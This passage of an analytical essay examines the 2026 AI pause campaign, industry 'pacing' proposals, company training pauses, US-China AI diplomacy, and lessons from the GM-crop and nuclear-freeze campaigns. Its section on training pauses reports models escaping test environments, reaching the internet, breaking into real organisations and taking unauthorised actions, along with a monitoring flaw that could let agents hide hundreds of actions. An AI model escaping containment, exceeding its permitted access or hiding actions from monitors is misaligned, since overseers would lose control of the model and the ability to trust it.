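Here N is the number of tokens in the test and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. When OpenAI tested its models on its own internal code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as in this formula, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and GPT-4 among 2.5. Pachocki thinks that new capabilities may appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, which corresponds to about two equally likely tokens, but he doesn't know which capabilities, and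 he is not proposing that range as the limit.

A limit on perplexity alone would be easy to get around. Perplexity measures the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, and misses later training, such as teaching the model to reason through a problem. The AI commentator thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A ceiling just beyond GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed most of the progress OpenAI made in that time. Companies also test on different data, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Pachocki accepts that the industry would need several measures.

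Nobody has agreed to a limit yet. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* describes Altman explaining to employees three proposals the industry had discussed. It expects OpenAI will find it hard to get every frontier developer to accept the same one.

#### How did pause campaigners respond?

Campaigners kept protesting, and Stop the AI Race held its September march on OpenAI and Anthropic five days after Amodei's essay. The executives had moved some way towards the group's demand, and on 23 September the heads of two leading AI companies told the United Nations Security Council that they were willing to slow down, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). But slowing down falls short of the conditional pause the group demands.

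Fournes treated that September as an opportunity, though his call to action was about politicians and the press rather than the companies. In a comment on an earlier post, he described the pause as partly a means to an end. He wrote that the movement's "real product" is a large group of citizens who understand the danger and would also support an international agency, methods of verification or simply the capacity to pause. By that standard, a partial measure such as a statement about pacing is useful if it brings any of these closer.

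The executives cite AI's capabilities as the reason for their proposals. Pachocki argues that AI may help find better training methods as early as 2027, which could make models improve faster than researchers learn to supervise them. He hopes sharing OpenAI's measurements will provide "a shared scientific basis for future pacing efforts". None of the executives mentions protesters in the reported explanations.

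### Why did OpenAI stop training?

OpenAI's training pauses are the nearest that any leading company has come to doing what campaigners ask.

| When, in 2026 | Company | What stopped | For how long | What preceded it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | Two weeks | A model escaped its test environment |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | The same |
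| August | Anthropic | Some higher-risk training, and outside tests of hacking ability | The training for several weeks | Its models had broken into real organisations during tests |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model reached the internet |

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, connects the August slowdown to an unreleased model's escape and says the company also moved resources to safety. OpenAI said it paused in September to strengthen its defences after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic presented its measures as improvements to alignment and security.

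These are ordinary reasons to switch off a faulty machine, and a company with no critics would have had them too. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so it also had to consider customers, regulators and possible lawsuits.

The pauses also differed from the campaign's demands in that OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and restart. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said it had not found an escape route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. It fixed the flaws and resumed training.

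Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported further weaknesses found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. If training could have restarted only after independent evaluators were satisfied, as PauseAI proposed in 2026, the pause might well have lasted longer than 11 days.

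Campaigners can still draw a useful lesson from it. OpenAI stopped training its best models for a week and a half without any obvious loss of position, although companies often argue that stopping is unthinkable in a race. But this is weak evidence of how much a company would lose by stopping for a year.

### Have protesters influenced company staff?

Staff at AI companies became more outspoken in 2026. Some signed *Pacing the Frontier*, Coxon resigned, and current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill. Boston 25 News reports that one of them, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said the most likely result of the present path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such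 games".

Employees who endorse a ban on what their employer is trying to build are taking a risk, and their support makes the bill more credible than a campaigner's could. But they base their arguments on the technology, and don't say that a march or a leaflet changed their minds. Many people who work on AI safety were worried about extinction before PauseAI existed, and PauseAI got some of its arguments from their community. The researchers may therefore have influenced the protesters more than the protesters influenced them.

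Protesters could have had a smaller effect that these statements would not show. An employee who already wants a pause may find it easier to say so after seeing others do it, as in Granovetter's model. Interviews could test this by asking former staff when they first considered speaking out and who they knew that had already done so.

### Washington and Beijing

The Trump administration has consistently refused to slow AI development. Two days after Amodei's essay, Trump asked on social media when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation. Executive Order 14409 rules out requiring companies to get a license before releasing new models, though it includes some national security measures.

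On 29 September the administration and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls and outside auditors. The accord was written to avoid regulation. It is voluntary, so nobody can enforce it, and it doesn't require anyone to slow down. Altman has since used it to argue for going further, saying that the companies agreed under the accord to establish safety standards and that discussing perplexity would help them do that. This might eventually lead to a common limit on capability.

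Trump has been slightly more flexible with China than with Congress. In September he and Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. On 14 November, before the two leaders' next meeting, about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and asked them to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence, according to an AFP report carried by Zougla, a Greek news site. Stop the AI Race had announced rallies in about twenty cities. Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer, thought only a treaty would work, because any company or country that slowed down alone would lose its lead.

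Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following Thursday. They agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which relies on the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds a Chinese account in which Xi called for the two countries to keep AI "under human control". The agreement covers military uses of AI and wouldn't prevent anyone from training a more powerful system. Xi made a similar agreement with President Biden in 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

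Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards, but when asked what those would be, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to the Romanian article *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes him being less accommodating in public at the same summit: "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (his preferred abbreviation for AI). He and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

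The two governments have done none of what campaigners asked. The channel could still be useful to campaigners, because if either country wants a treaty, its officials will need some experience of discussing AI risks with the other side.

### Two earlier campaigns

#### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Campaigners against genetically modified crops got something close to a pause in Europe. Green groups had opposed the technology since the 1980s, but most Europeans took little notice and governments hardly regulated it before 1990. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Several European countries banned crops that the European Union had approved, supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their products, and in June 1999 five governments refused to approve any new modified crops. Europe then approved none for several years.

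The protests were small, sometimes just a few people in superhero costumes, and the biotechnology companies were rich. That is encouraging for a campaign that draws a few hundred people to a march. The timing also resembles 2026. Public opinion changed after the mad cow disease crisis and the cloning of Dolly the sheep. Neither involved modified crops, but they made people distrust food regulators and genetic science. Activists had already made the same case for a decade without much success. They needed the shock, but it might not have led to any particular change if nobody had been ready with a demand.

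But European shoppers gained little from genetically modified food, while hundreds of millions of people use AI and like it. Supermarkets could drop an ingredient to please customers, whereas frontier AI developers are spending in pursuit of distant rewards and care less about any one group of buyers. Campaigners against modified food also had allies in government, especially Green parties, and a single country could act on its own.

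The most important difference is that European campaigners could count a result limited to Europe as a success, because they wanted to keep modified crops out of their own fields and food. By 2018 Europeans were growing about 0.1 million hectares of these crops, while American farmers were growing more than 70 million. A pause that covered Europe but left the United States free to continue would do very little for people who fear superintelligence.

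#### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze campaign faced a problem closer to PauseAI's. In 1980 the American researcher Randall Forsberg called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Both countries would stop at the same time, and their compliance would be verified. In 1982 voters supported the idea in most of the states that held referendums on it. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, but the Senate rejected it that autumn. President Reagan opposed a freeze throughout and won re-election easily in 1984.

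The nuclear freeze never happened, but in 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed a treaty to destroy an entire class of missiles. In that respect, the treaty went further than the campaign had asked. Historians disagree about why it happened. Some think the movement made arms control politically necessary for Reagan, whose language about the Soviet Union softened in early 1984. Others give most of the credit to Gorbachev, who came to power a year later.

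In an interview in KMUW's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), Casar cites Cold War nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union as proof that rivals can agree, and says that American rules would show China that the United States is serious about a deal. The comparison supports him up to a point, since the superpowers negotiated despite deep distrust. But they had some advantages, because two governments owned nearly all the weapons, satellites could count missile silos, and nobody made money from using a warhead. Private companies build frontier AI and earn a great deal from it, and a training run is harder to detect by satellite.

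The movements also differ in size. The freeze campaign drew about a million people to Central Park in one day and still lost in the Senate. It got only a partial result after seven years, with help from a change of leadership in Moscow. PauseAI can't expect a few hundred marchers to win a treaty, but it can reasonably hope for a smaller concession from a government that refuses a pause.

### What would have happened without the campaign?

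The answer depends on whether we imagine the absence of one group or of the whole campaign. If PauseAI, which has spent about $200,000 a year, had never existed, the Future of Life Institute and MIRI would still have argued for stopping. If nobody had argued for it since 2023, a senator looking for a strong response to a crisis might not have had the word "pause" to use. The rough judgements below are about the protest and lobbying groups.

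| What happened | Without the pause groups | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | Almost certainly the same | Security failures were enough to explain them |
| Executives' calls to "pace" AI | Probably much the same | The same executives had warned of extinction in 2023 |
| Google's early access for British testers | Perhaps later, or not at all | PauseAI organised the politicians' complaint |
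| The Sanders–Casar bill | Probably some bill, possibly without a pause | Sanders already wanted to restrain the industry |
| The US–China safety channel | Almost certainly the same | Neither leader has any visible connection to the campaign |

The groups' clearest contribution is therefore also one of the smallest changes, partly because outsiders can detect some kinds of influence more easily than others. A letter written by a group and signed by 63 politicians leaves a record, but an aide who first took AI seriously after meeting a constituent probably won't mention the meeting when a bill appears two years later. The table may understate that kind of influence, and it could also overstate the importance of the letter to Google because that case is easy to describe.

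PauseAI US could learn more than anyone now knows about whether its visits to congressional offices win support for a pause. It can't visit every office at once, so it could choose at random which ones its volunteers visit first. Suppose they visit 100 offices one year and leave another 100 until the next, and that before the second round 15 members in the first group sponsor a pause bill, compared with 5 in the second. That gap of ten percentage points would be about 2.4 times its standard error, so it would be unlikely to arise by chance. If the numbers were 8 and 5, the group couldn't tell whether the visits had made a difference, and reliably detecting a gap that small would take many more offices than Congress has.
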